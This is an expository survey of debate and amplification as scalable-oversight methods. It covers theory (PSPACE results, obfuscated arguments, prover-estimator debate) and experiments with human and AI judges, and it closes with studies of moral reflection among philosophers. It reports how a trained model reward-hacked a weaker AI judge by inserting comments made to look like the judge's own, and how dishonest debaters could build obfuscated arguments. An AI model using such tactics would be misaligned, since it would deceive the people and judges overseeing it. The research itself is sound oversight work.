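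Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving, Christiano and Amodei treat this as an empirical question for any particular setting, but they show what would follow in an idealized one. They replace the judge with a fixed computer program H and assume the debaters can compute anything. H runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input.

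If H answers questions q alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If one system proposes an answer x and H checks it, they can solve the problems in NP, which have solutions that are easy to check though perhaps hard to find. With an opponent who replies y, Alice can win exactly when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it would need exponentially many steps.

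Counting primes shows how checking one line of argument can replace checking every case. There are 18 primes up to 64, but suppose Alice claims 19. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and she claims 11 up to 32 and 8 from 33 to 64. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice splits it into 4 from 33 to 48 and 4 from 49 to 64, but the last range contains only 3. Bob keeps choosing the half with the false count, and after six splits Alice has to claim that 51 is prime. The judge only has to check that the parts add up and that 51 is 3 × 17. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, this would take 100 splits instead of 2¹⁰⁰ checks. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false count to dispute.

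In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that the judge needs to read very little. They consider a computation made of s simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, that operation's result and its two inputs, which together take log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations. Like the 2018 theorem, this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

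In theory, amplification can solve the same problems as debate, since PSPACE is also the class of problems solvable by recursion of polynomial depth. But debate can be shallower. To find the best of 1,000 destinations, Alice names one, Bob names a better one if he can, and the judge compares the two. A tree of copies comparing destinations in pairs would need ten levels.

### A flaw that neither side can find

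Real debaters can't compute everything. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could exploit this by building *obfuscated arguments*. Both sides know that such an argument is wrong somewhere, but neither knows where.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two different large primes. Bob can run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice argues that the number has no factor up to its square root, and splits this into claims about the lower and upper halves of the range. One of the two is false. In the game about counting primes, Bob always knew which half to dispute. Here, knowing that at every stage would let him factor the number, and there is no known efficient way to do so. If he guesses, his chance of reaching the factor after about 1,000 halvings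 is negligible. He almost always ends up disputing a number that isn't a factor, and Alice wins.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since an honest debater might explain to the judge why factors are so hard to find. They were more worried about dishonest arguments in physics debates between people that they couldn't tell apart from honest ones. A dishonest debater can produce such an argument by picking many subclaims that are each probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, and arguing that each one supports his answer. If his answer is wrong, about half the subclaims are false, but he doesn't need to know which.

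Checking steps at random helps only with some arguments. If an argument has 1,000 steps and a single error would ruin it, checking 30 random steps has a 3% chance of finding that error. If it takes at least 100 errors to ruin the argument, the same 30 checks have about a 96% chance of finding an error in a ruined one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust only arguments that were small enough or robust enough for a random search to work, and that many important decisions don't rest on such arguments. They expected amplification to have the same limit.

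### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to allow only arguments that the honest side can work through in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers short questions. A task is a T-step procedure that consults the oracle along the way. One debater, Alice, writes out all the steps. The other, Bob, points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Each debater may question separate copies of the other, which makes it harder for either to change their story halfway through.

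If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest side's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is.

A second theorem allows human answers to vary at random. Suppose a researcher wants to know from published studies whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes one study as flawed and must state the probability that a person would agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study alone, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them agree with her.

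This theorem assumes that the task is *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if the probabilities of the human answers all shift by at most e, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K × e. K can be about 1 when the final answer depends on the average of 1,000 judgements, and about 1,000 when all of them have to be favourable. The number of human judgements the protocol needs grows with K², so in the second case it would take less work to check everything. Even with K = 1, the published protocol samples the disputed judgement about 20 million times. The theorem is about how the number of human judgements grows, and the published constants are far too large for practical use.

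Both theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that a person could in principle have checked the whole written argument. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate would work for arguments too long for anyone to write out, but this reply does not cover them. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens if the oracle is wrong about some questions.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

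*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that nobody writes out in full, but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, says which, and splits it again. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's estimate. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she named its direction correctly.

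Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of them false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same again, the error shrinks to 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from the obfuscation.

The difficulty is that Bob can cast the same doubt on a true argument. The theorem therefore guarantees an honest Alice a positive payoff only under two assumptions about her way of splitting the question:

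- *Provability.* Some available debater can correctly answer every subquestion that arises, for nearly all the questions in training.
- *Stability.* If each subanswer has at most a probability e of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρe of changing, for a fixed number ρ.

In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A claim that requires all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10.

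With d levels of splitting, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice needs neither assumption. Bob needs only modestly more computing power than Alice, but his computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per split. So q has to stay small, because this factor is 4,096 with four subclaims and about a billion with ten. If stability fails, the protocol may reject a true argument, but on average it still doesn't reward false ones.

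The theorem is about averages over many questions, so an individual verdict may be wrong. Its proof builds Bob by correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody would have during training. This shows that a good enough estimator exists, but training would still have to find one. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

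*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol whose guarantees hold in the worst case instead of on average. It also restores the stronger standard of the earliest work, which requires honesty to be the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They construct proofs in which a single untrusted system convinces a checker who consults the human oracle only a few times. No such method can work for every task, because a conclusion might depend on every judgement being right. Their method works if changing a small fraction of the judgements would not change the conclusion, or if the oracle has a simple algebraic structure. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, which would deal with careless answers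 but not with a shared bias.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a different objection. The PSPACE theorem does not cover how AI systems learn, so it does not establish that a human judge could supervise systems that solve PSPACE problems. The paper proposes putting learning at the centre of the theory.

### From the judge's verdicts to the judge's values

Suppose all the assumptions hold. Let D be the answer that a debate produces, and let V be the answer that someone would reach by following the instructions in full and asking the judge at every step. The distance from the judge's full-consideration attitude, A*, then has two parts:

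|D − A*| ≤ |D − V| + |V − A*|

The theorems are about the first part. They show that a short game can match a very long calculation built from the judge's own verdicts, but they do not bound the second part. If V is 0.7 and A* is 0.4, a perfect debate returns 0.7 and is wrong by 0.3.

The oracle is also fixed, so the judge answers a given question in the same way, or with the same probabilities, however long the calculation runs. A person who reflects for a year may answer it differently. In the tree about the voting age, Hugh rated the harm at 2 after an hour. If he had taught sixteen-year-olds for ten years, he might rate it at 1 or at 5, and adding more one-hour copies of him won't show which.

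A defender of HCH or debate could reply that the questions can contain arguments. The instructions can have Hugh read two pages by an experienced teacher before he is asked how bad the harm is. This does capture changes of mind that a short text can produce. But someone has to decide which texts he reads and in what order, so choosing an idealization procedure now means choosing the instructions. For Denise, one set of instructions could begin with the essay on charity and another with the pianist's memoir. Debate could correctly establish where each leads, and the two results would contradict each other.

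Irving and colleagues saw part of this problem. They ask whether people can be argued out of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with, and worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because one already likes its conclusion. They take their PSPACE argument to suggest that, above some threshold, a judge is good enough and only the debaters' abilities matter. Known-answer tests can show whether judges reach that threshold on factual questions. On questions of value, experimenters can still test whether the judge's opinion settles by asking for it after every statement, as Irving and colleagues suggest, and treating a debate as a failure if the opinion is still swinging at the end.

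### Whether value questions come apart

Both methods also assume that a person can judge the parts of a question separately. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei discuss a choice between two designs for a transit system, where copies of the model could estimate costs, compare waiting times and look for risks. They write that combining the results requires value judgements about how to compare benefits and which risks to accept. They hope the model will learn these judgements from the human along with everything else. Their outline splits the comparison of costs further, until one copy has to evaluate "our intrinsic time preferences", meaning how much people care about the present compared with the future. Separating that question from the others doesn't make it easier to answer.

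Irving and colleagues think that debate handles several lines of evidence perfectly if they combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure about other cases. Values often don't combine by addition. Suppose that in some country sixteen-year-olds may work full time, pay income tax and join the army, but may not vote. Three copies of Hugh each consider one of these facts, and each finds it slightly unfair that someone in that position can't vote. The top Hugh adds up three slight unfairnesses, but a Hugh who had considered all three facts together might have been outraged that the country treats these people as adults whenever it wants something from them.

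The top Hugh can avoid this mistake by giving one copy all three facts. This works as long as the considerations that affect one another fit into a single question. With 30 considerations, there are 435 pairs and more than a billion combinations, and Hugh would need to know in advance which of them mattered.

Some moral knowledge may not take the form of an argument. Barnes and Christiano distinguish what people know by reasoning step by step from what they know by generalizing from experience, and debate is designed to check step-by-step reasoning. A teacher's sense of what sixteen-year-olds are ready for probably comes mostly from experience. A debater who had learned to share that sense might be unable to defend it to a judge who had never met a class of teenagers.

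The theorems also favour some moral views over others. If a policy is right whenever its total benefits clearly exceed its total costs, a few mistaken estimates won't change the conclusion, so the argument is stable. If a policy is acceptable only when it violates nobody's rights, showing that it is acceptable requires a separate claim about each person affected, while showing that it is unacceptable requires only one victim. With 1,000 people, a prover defending the policy could halve the group ten times, with a ρ of 2 at each split. Her guaranteed payoff would then fall to 1/2,048, and training might need on the order of 1,000 debates to yield a useful signal, about as many as there are people to check.

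## Experiments with amplification and debate

The theorems about amplification and debate assume judges who handle small questions well and AI systems that play almost perfectly. Experiments with people and language models show how well the procedures work without those assumptions, though nearly all use questions with known answers.

### The shared design

Experimenters need a judge who can't answer reliably alone. They either hide information from the judge, such as the story that a question is about, or pick a judge with less skill than the advisers. The judge answers with and without the procedure, and the experimenters count the right answers. This design goes back to a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, known as *sandwiching* because the AI is more capable than the judges but less capable than the experts who supply the standard. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for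 Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early trial. People who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without help.

The apparent size of a gain depends on the baseline. In *direct answering*, the judge sees the question and the possible answers and gets no help. In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so consultancy is fairly easy to beat. If the experimenters have hidden a text from the judge, they can also measure how well judges do with the whole text, which is roughly the best that a debate about it could achieve.

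In the first debate experiment, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei reported in 2018, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59% of the time when the pixels were random, and 89% of the time when two opposing systems took turns choosing them.

### Splitting a task among people

Researchers have tested amplification far less than debate. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried their training method on algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a short program in place of the human.

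The research organization Ought (2020) studied splitting with human participants and no machine learning. It wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each argument was a tree, with a main claim at the top and supporting claims below it. Participants evaluated it one step at a time, with very little context at each step. Evaluations of the main claim alone separated true claims from false ones no better than chance, but evaluations of trees with one or two levels of support did better than chance across a range of settings.

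Ought concluded that people working in this way can tell some valid arguments from some invalid ones, but warned that its methods had limitations. The result is encouraging for the idea that a judgement can still be sound when the work is split into small parts. But the experiment's two-level tree is very small compared with HCH, and film reviews have little in common with the questions HCH is supposed to answer.

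### Debates about a hidden story

Much of the early work on debate used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions, mostly about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers argued for the right answer and for a tempting wrong one, and picked out short extracts in support. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the story. Workers who also saw the extracts did better than those who had only the story, but adding the arguments did not help further.

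Neither argument included a response to the other, which might explain the failure. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes for each decision. Under the milder of two scoring rules, judges chose the right answer 75% of the time when they saw only extracts, 73% when they also read the arguments, and 72% when they read the counter-arguments too. None of these differences was statistically significant.

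*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result from a different set-up. The judges never saw the story and could question the debaters for as many rounds as they liked, though extra rounds slightly lowered their score. Most debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Someone with no help could only have guessed. Because some questions were faulty, even a perfect judge would probably have scored only about 92.5%.

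When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. A human consultant arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, so having an opponent to challenge it was less useful.

Language models soon became good enough at arguing for debate between them to help. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of story and gave the debaters a tool that marked their quotations as genuine. With their most persuasive debaters, judges scored as follows:

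| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

To vary persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues had one model write several versions of each argument and a second model pick the one most likely to persuade the judge. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This supports the central hope of debate, that truth is easier to defend than falsehood. Julian Michael cautions in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in the consultancy comparison sided with the consultant too often, about 90% of the time. Michael and two co-authors then trained a better-calibrated judge, and debate was still the only procedure in which stronger advisers significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

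### Judges who see the same evidence

Debaters who can quote from a story the judge can't see are partly supplying the judge with evidence. To test whether debate also helps the judge reason, experimenters have to show the judge everything the debaters see.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks they tested, which included reading, mathematics, logic and questions about images. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, though it didn't beat giving the judge the article. On the other tasks, debate gave a judge weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone.

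They also let advisers choose which answer to defend. Consultants convinced the judge equally often whether they had chosen the right or the wrong answer. In a debate, judges were much better at noticing when the first debater had chosen wrongly, but slightly worse at agreeing when the choice was right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain why results without hidden information are so mixed. A strong model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges the solution. The baseline leaves out the critic but lets the first model defend its answer. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, on a scale that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, and made no difference in the other two.

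In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one. Where debate worked, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic. Because there were only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

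In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) looked at how performance in debate changes with a model's general ability. The overseer performed better as its general ability increased, while the performance of the side trying to deceive it stayed level. A capable judge may therefore remain effective against a very persuasive opponent. But across the four oversight games they studied, including debate, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

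### Judges who already hold a view

Nobody has strong opinions about an obscure science-fiction story before reading it, but many people have opinions about votes at sixteen. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Their accuracy changed as follows:

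| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but half of that gap arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy. They abandoned a correct answer in 23% of consultancies and 9% of debates. For sceptics, the difference between the two procedures was not significant. The sceptics also began almost as accurate as everyone else, so their general outlook can't have made them much less accurate on these claims.

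Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote questions about little-known science and technology in which a false general belief would lead to a false specific answer. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think that American policy on them in the 1970s only funded exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half of the 507 participants held the false general belief.

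Participants who read a debate improved from 41% to 58% accuracy. In a separate group, accuracy fell from 51% to 49% after consultancy. The debate group happened to start lower, so the final figures are a fairer comparison than the changes. They favour debate, but 58% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were also right 58% of the time, though the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

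AI judges did less well. When not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% accuracy after reading the debates, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Most of the others showed no significant change. These are not the newest models, and several were right more than 80% of the time without the debates. Still, language models can't safely replace human judges in debate experiments.

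### Training models by debate

The experiments so far used debate to help a judge decide. Its advocates mainly want to use debate to train models to give answers that would survive an opponent's criticism. A model trained against a judge may instead learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution, and its votes determined the reward. The model soon learned tricks such as adding comments written to look like the judge's own. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising.

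In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider stable accuracy more important than the extra two points, because trainers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop.

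This success depended on careful balancing. When critics could write as much as they liked, they won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long criticisms. A word limit prevented this but also left critics less room to explain subtle errors. Critics instructed to confirm correct solutions still learned to nitpick, because the reward favoured it.

An earlier experiment suggests that training models to debate can improve their arguments even when nobody gets to reply. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained some models to win single-turn debates and others to be persuasive consultants. They showed judges one argument for each answer in both cases, so the two formats looked the same. Judges were more accurate with the arguments from the models trained to debate.

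### Whether more rounds help

Several of these experiments varied the length of the debate or added another stage of discussion:

| Experiment | Addition | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | A round of counter-arguments | Flat, 73% to 72% |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | More turns | Little effect |
| Arnesen and colleagues | A second turn | Flat |
| Elasky and colleagues | Rebuttals after the first critique | Flat |
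| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | A rebuttal in training, ordinary judge | No advantage |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | A rebuttal in training, weakened judge | Rose |
| Carro, Mester and colleagues | Group discussion among people after the debate | Flat, 63% to 62% |
| Carro, Mester and colleagues | Discussion to consensus among three copies of one AI judge | Fell, 49% to 44% |
| Carro, Mester and colleagues | Discussion among seven varied AI judges | Rose, 58% to 64% |

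Most of the benefit of debate seems to come from the first exchange, when the judge sees a good objection and checks it. In the pairings where Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

Rebuttal did help when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. A critic who invented quotations could easily mislead this judge. Letting the other side reply brought the trained model's accuracy almost back to its level with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. An extra round is useful if the judge has been misled and someone can still correct the mistake.

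The discussions among AI judges went wrong because of conformity. When three copies of the same model had to agree, a judge in the minority was about ten times as likely to switch as one in the majority. When the copies didn't have to agree, minority judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In more varied groups, the pattern reversed. As in the jury theorem, similar judges add little independent evidence.

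Some evidence suggests that people stop deliberating too soon. Michael and colleagues let judges decide when to end a debate. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round, and in another 8%, they had stopped immediately after changing their minds, before anyone could challenge their new reasoning. These figures don't establish that stopping early caused the errors, because judges may also have stopped after one round in many debates that they got right. Randomly assigning the length of each debate would be a better test.

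All of these questions are also small. In theory, debate needs many turns when an argument is far too long for the judge to check, which is hardly the case for a comprehension question about one story. The flat results are therefore weak evidence against long debates on very large questions, but better evidence against assuming that another round will improve an ordinary debate.

### From facts to values

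In the best of these experiments, judges reached correct answers that they could not have reached alone. Extending this result to the question of the voting age requires assuming that someone defending the attitude the judge would hold after full consideration has the same kind of advantage as someone defending a true claim.

That premise is plausible for some mistakes about values. A debater can point out that a judge has a fact wrong or is contradicting herself, and the judge can check this on the spot, just as she can check a quotation from the hidden story. But suppose the judge would come to care more about young people's independence after years of reflection. A debater can't quote from reflection that hasn't happened yet, so the judge has to recognize the better view when she hears it, and a view she would reject on reflection may sound just as good.

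If a judge ends up about as accurate as the critic, as in the results of Elasky and colleagues, then to help with a question of value the critic must also be better than the judge at telling what the judge would think on full consideration. An AI system could know everything about elections and still lack this ability.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) comes closest to testing debate on moral questions. Language models debated subjective questions before a judge, and they were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. In most proposals for debate, both debaters are copies of one model and so share its opinions. If the model favours letting sixteen-year-olds vote, that side will get the better advocate in every debate, whatever the judge's values are. The experiment's judge was also a language model, and because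 the questions had no correct answers, it wasn't possible to measure whether the verdicts were good.

Using human judges would also cause problems. Recchia and colleagues (2025) warn in *Confirmation bias* that people are more likely to defer inappropriately to a system they think knows more than they do. Deferring to a knowledgeable system is often sensible on a factual question, but a system can know a lot about elections without knowing how much a particular judge should care about independence. Michael and colleagues point out that debaters would need to learn about the judge's circumstances, values and goals, and could use the opportunity to get her to accept a framing that works against her interests. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues similarly expect an AI judge to have more trouble detecting flattering or merely plausible arguments when there is no objective answer.

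Researchers could study the premise by adapting the hidden-story design. They could collect a hundred hours of interviews about the voting age with teenagers, parents and teachers, and pay a random group of people to listen to all of them before giving an opinion. Judges from the same population would hear only a one-hour debate between systems that had the full transcripts. Suppose 45% of people support votes at sixteen without help, and 62% do after hearing all the interviews. If the debate brings support to about 60%, it has reproduced most of the effect of the longer deliberation. If it brings support to 35%, it has failed to reproduce that effect. Researchers could learn from this whether debate preserves what people get from a long process, but not whether a hundred hours bring people closer to A*.

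Researchers could also run each debate twice, the second time with debaters trained to hold the opposite opinions from those in the first. If the judges' verdicts changed with the debaters' opinions, the procedure would be measuring the debaters' values instead of the judges'.

A more ambitious experiment would compare verdicts with what people later endorse. Suppose a town plans to close its main street to cars for a year, and 40% of residents support this beforehand. A random group hears a debate first, and their support rises to 55%. After the year, researchers survey residents who never heard the debate, so that nobody is defending an opinion they gave earlier. If 60% of these residents now want the street to stay closed, the debate moved opinion in the same direction as experience did. If the debate had lowered support to 30%, it would have moved opinion in the opposite direction. A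 third group could hear only one side, to test whether debate does better than ordinary persuasion.

Later endorsement isn't A* either, since people may get used to whatever they live with. Opening the main street to cars for a year in a second town, where it has been closed for years, could help separate learning from habit. If residents of both towns end up wanting the street closed, they have probably learned something about living with and without traffic. If residents of each town prefer whatever they have just had, the later survey mostly measures habit, and a debate deserves little credit for predicting it.

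## Experiments on thinking longer about moral questions

Experimenters can test moral judgements without knowing the right answers. They change something that ought not to matter, such as the order of two cases, and see whether people's judgements change. If careful thought removes such distortions, they should be smaller among people who think for longer or have more practice.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

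Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave hypothetical moral cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order of the cases influenced the judgments of all three groups about equally. Three years later, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 academics from other fields.

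In the case called Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Drop is like Push, except that a lever drops the victim onto the track. Each participant judged Switch and one of the other two, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

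| | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Rated Push and Switch the same | 24% | 45% |
| Rated Drop and Switch the same | 46% | 70% |

These figures combine both groups, and the philosophers were not detectably less affected than the others. Those who specialized in ethics seemed, if anything, more affected than the other philosophers. Among the ethics specialists, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The difference between these two groups of philosophers could be due to chance.

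Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and did not let them answer until 15 seconds after they had finished reading. These participants typically spent 98 seconds on the first case, twice as long as the other participants. Reflection changed their answers, since 39% of them rated the two cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. But there was no sign that reflection made the order of the cases matter less.

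The order of the cases was random, so if each person has an A*, the two groups should have had about the same average A*. Their average ratings of Switch differed by a full point, so at least one group's rating must have been half a point or more away from that average A*.

A philosopher might defend the effect as an attempt to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may notice that diverting the boxcar also sacrifices one person for five, and judge it more harshly. But consistency could equally have made people who began with Switch more lenient about Push, and their ratings of Push fell only from 5.5 to 5.2. If people were trying to be consistent, their effort would preserve the influence of the first case instead of removing it, which would be a small example of path dependence.

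The same participants also chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of how many people would be saved, and 79% did when they were described in terms of how many would die. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the preference for certainty reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on a second case, but answers to that case were closer to an even split.

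General principles may be steadier than judgements about cases. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In the later experiment, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

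Other researchers have since confirmed the order effects among philosophers, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) tested a different bias, in which people judge an action differently depending on whether they or someone else would perform it. Philosophers showed this bias about as strongly as other people but in the opposite direction, so training may replace one bias with another.

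### Whether a minute counts as reflection

Some philosophers dismiss experiments like these because quick answers to a questionnaire aren't the considered judgements that philosophy relies on. In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tested that objection in five experiments with about 1,800 online participants. They tried four ways of making people think harder: a delay of 40 to 60 seconds, double pay for the "right" answer, a warning that participants would have to explain their answers, and a mathematical puzzle beforehand.

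The cases were about knowledge and language, not morals, and Kneer and colleagues chose ones on which most philosophers agree. In one, Wanda reads the time from a clot that stopped days ago but happens to show the right time. Most philosophers say she doesn't know what time it is, while many other people say she does. In another, Kate has learned when Elizabeth I died, goes blank in the exam, and hesitantly writes the correct year. Most philosophers think knowing something requires believing it. But in the control group, more than 80% of those asked whether Kate knew the date said yes, compared with only about 30% of those asked whether she believed it. The gap is very large (an effect size of h = 1.15, where 0.8 counts as large).

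None of the four methods detectably narrowed it. The only clear effect across all five experiments was in the second trial of the clock case, with 264 people, where promising extra pay made participants more likely to disagree with the philosophers. People who took longer of their own accord, or who said they enjoyed analytical thinking, gave much the same answers as everyone else. The experiments would probably have detected a moderate effect of reflection, but could have missed a small one.

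One objection is that the participants, who earned between 20 and 50 cents, may not have thought much harder. In online tests, a delay did not improve people's performance on cognitive tasks, but a short training session about common biases did, as did asking people to justify their decisions. However, Kneer and colleagues also asked participants for justifications, and this did not bring their answers closer to the philosophers' view.

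An answer that survives reflection may also be what people really think. In another of the cases, the head of a film studio adopts a profitable policy without caring how it affects the films. People are more likely to say he knew what the policy would do to the films when it makes them worse than when it makes them better. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) challenges the idea that this pattern is a mistake. In its three experiments, participants saw both versions together, took a test of reflective thinking, and were given an explanation of the effect. The order effects are harder to defend in this way, because hardly anyone would say on reflection that the wrongness of diverting a boxcar depends on which case they read first.

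### Analysing one's reasons

Asking people to analyse their preferences can also make their judgements worse. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated strawberry jams. Those who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert tasters than those who did not. In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Their choices matched expert opinion less well if they had analysed their reasons or evaluated every feature of every course. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws attention to considerations that don't matter much, while evaluating many features makes the options look more alike.

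Expert opinion is a questionable standard here, since a student may like a jam that experts don't. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) instead judged students' choices by their own later satisfaction. Students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it a few weeks later than students who hadn't. But Wilson and colleagues point out that a change of attitude doesn't by itself show that reflection did harm. They expect analysing reasons to change attitudes mostly when people know little about the subject, when their feelings and beliefs conflict, or when a reason against their first reaction happens to come to mind.

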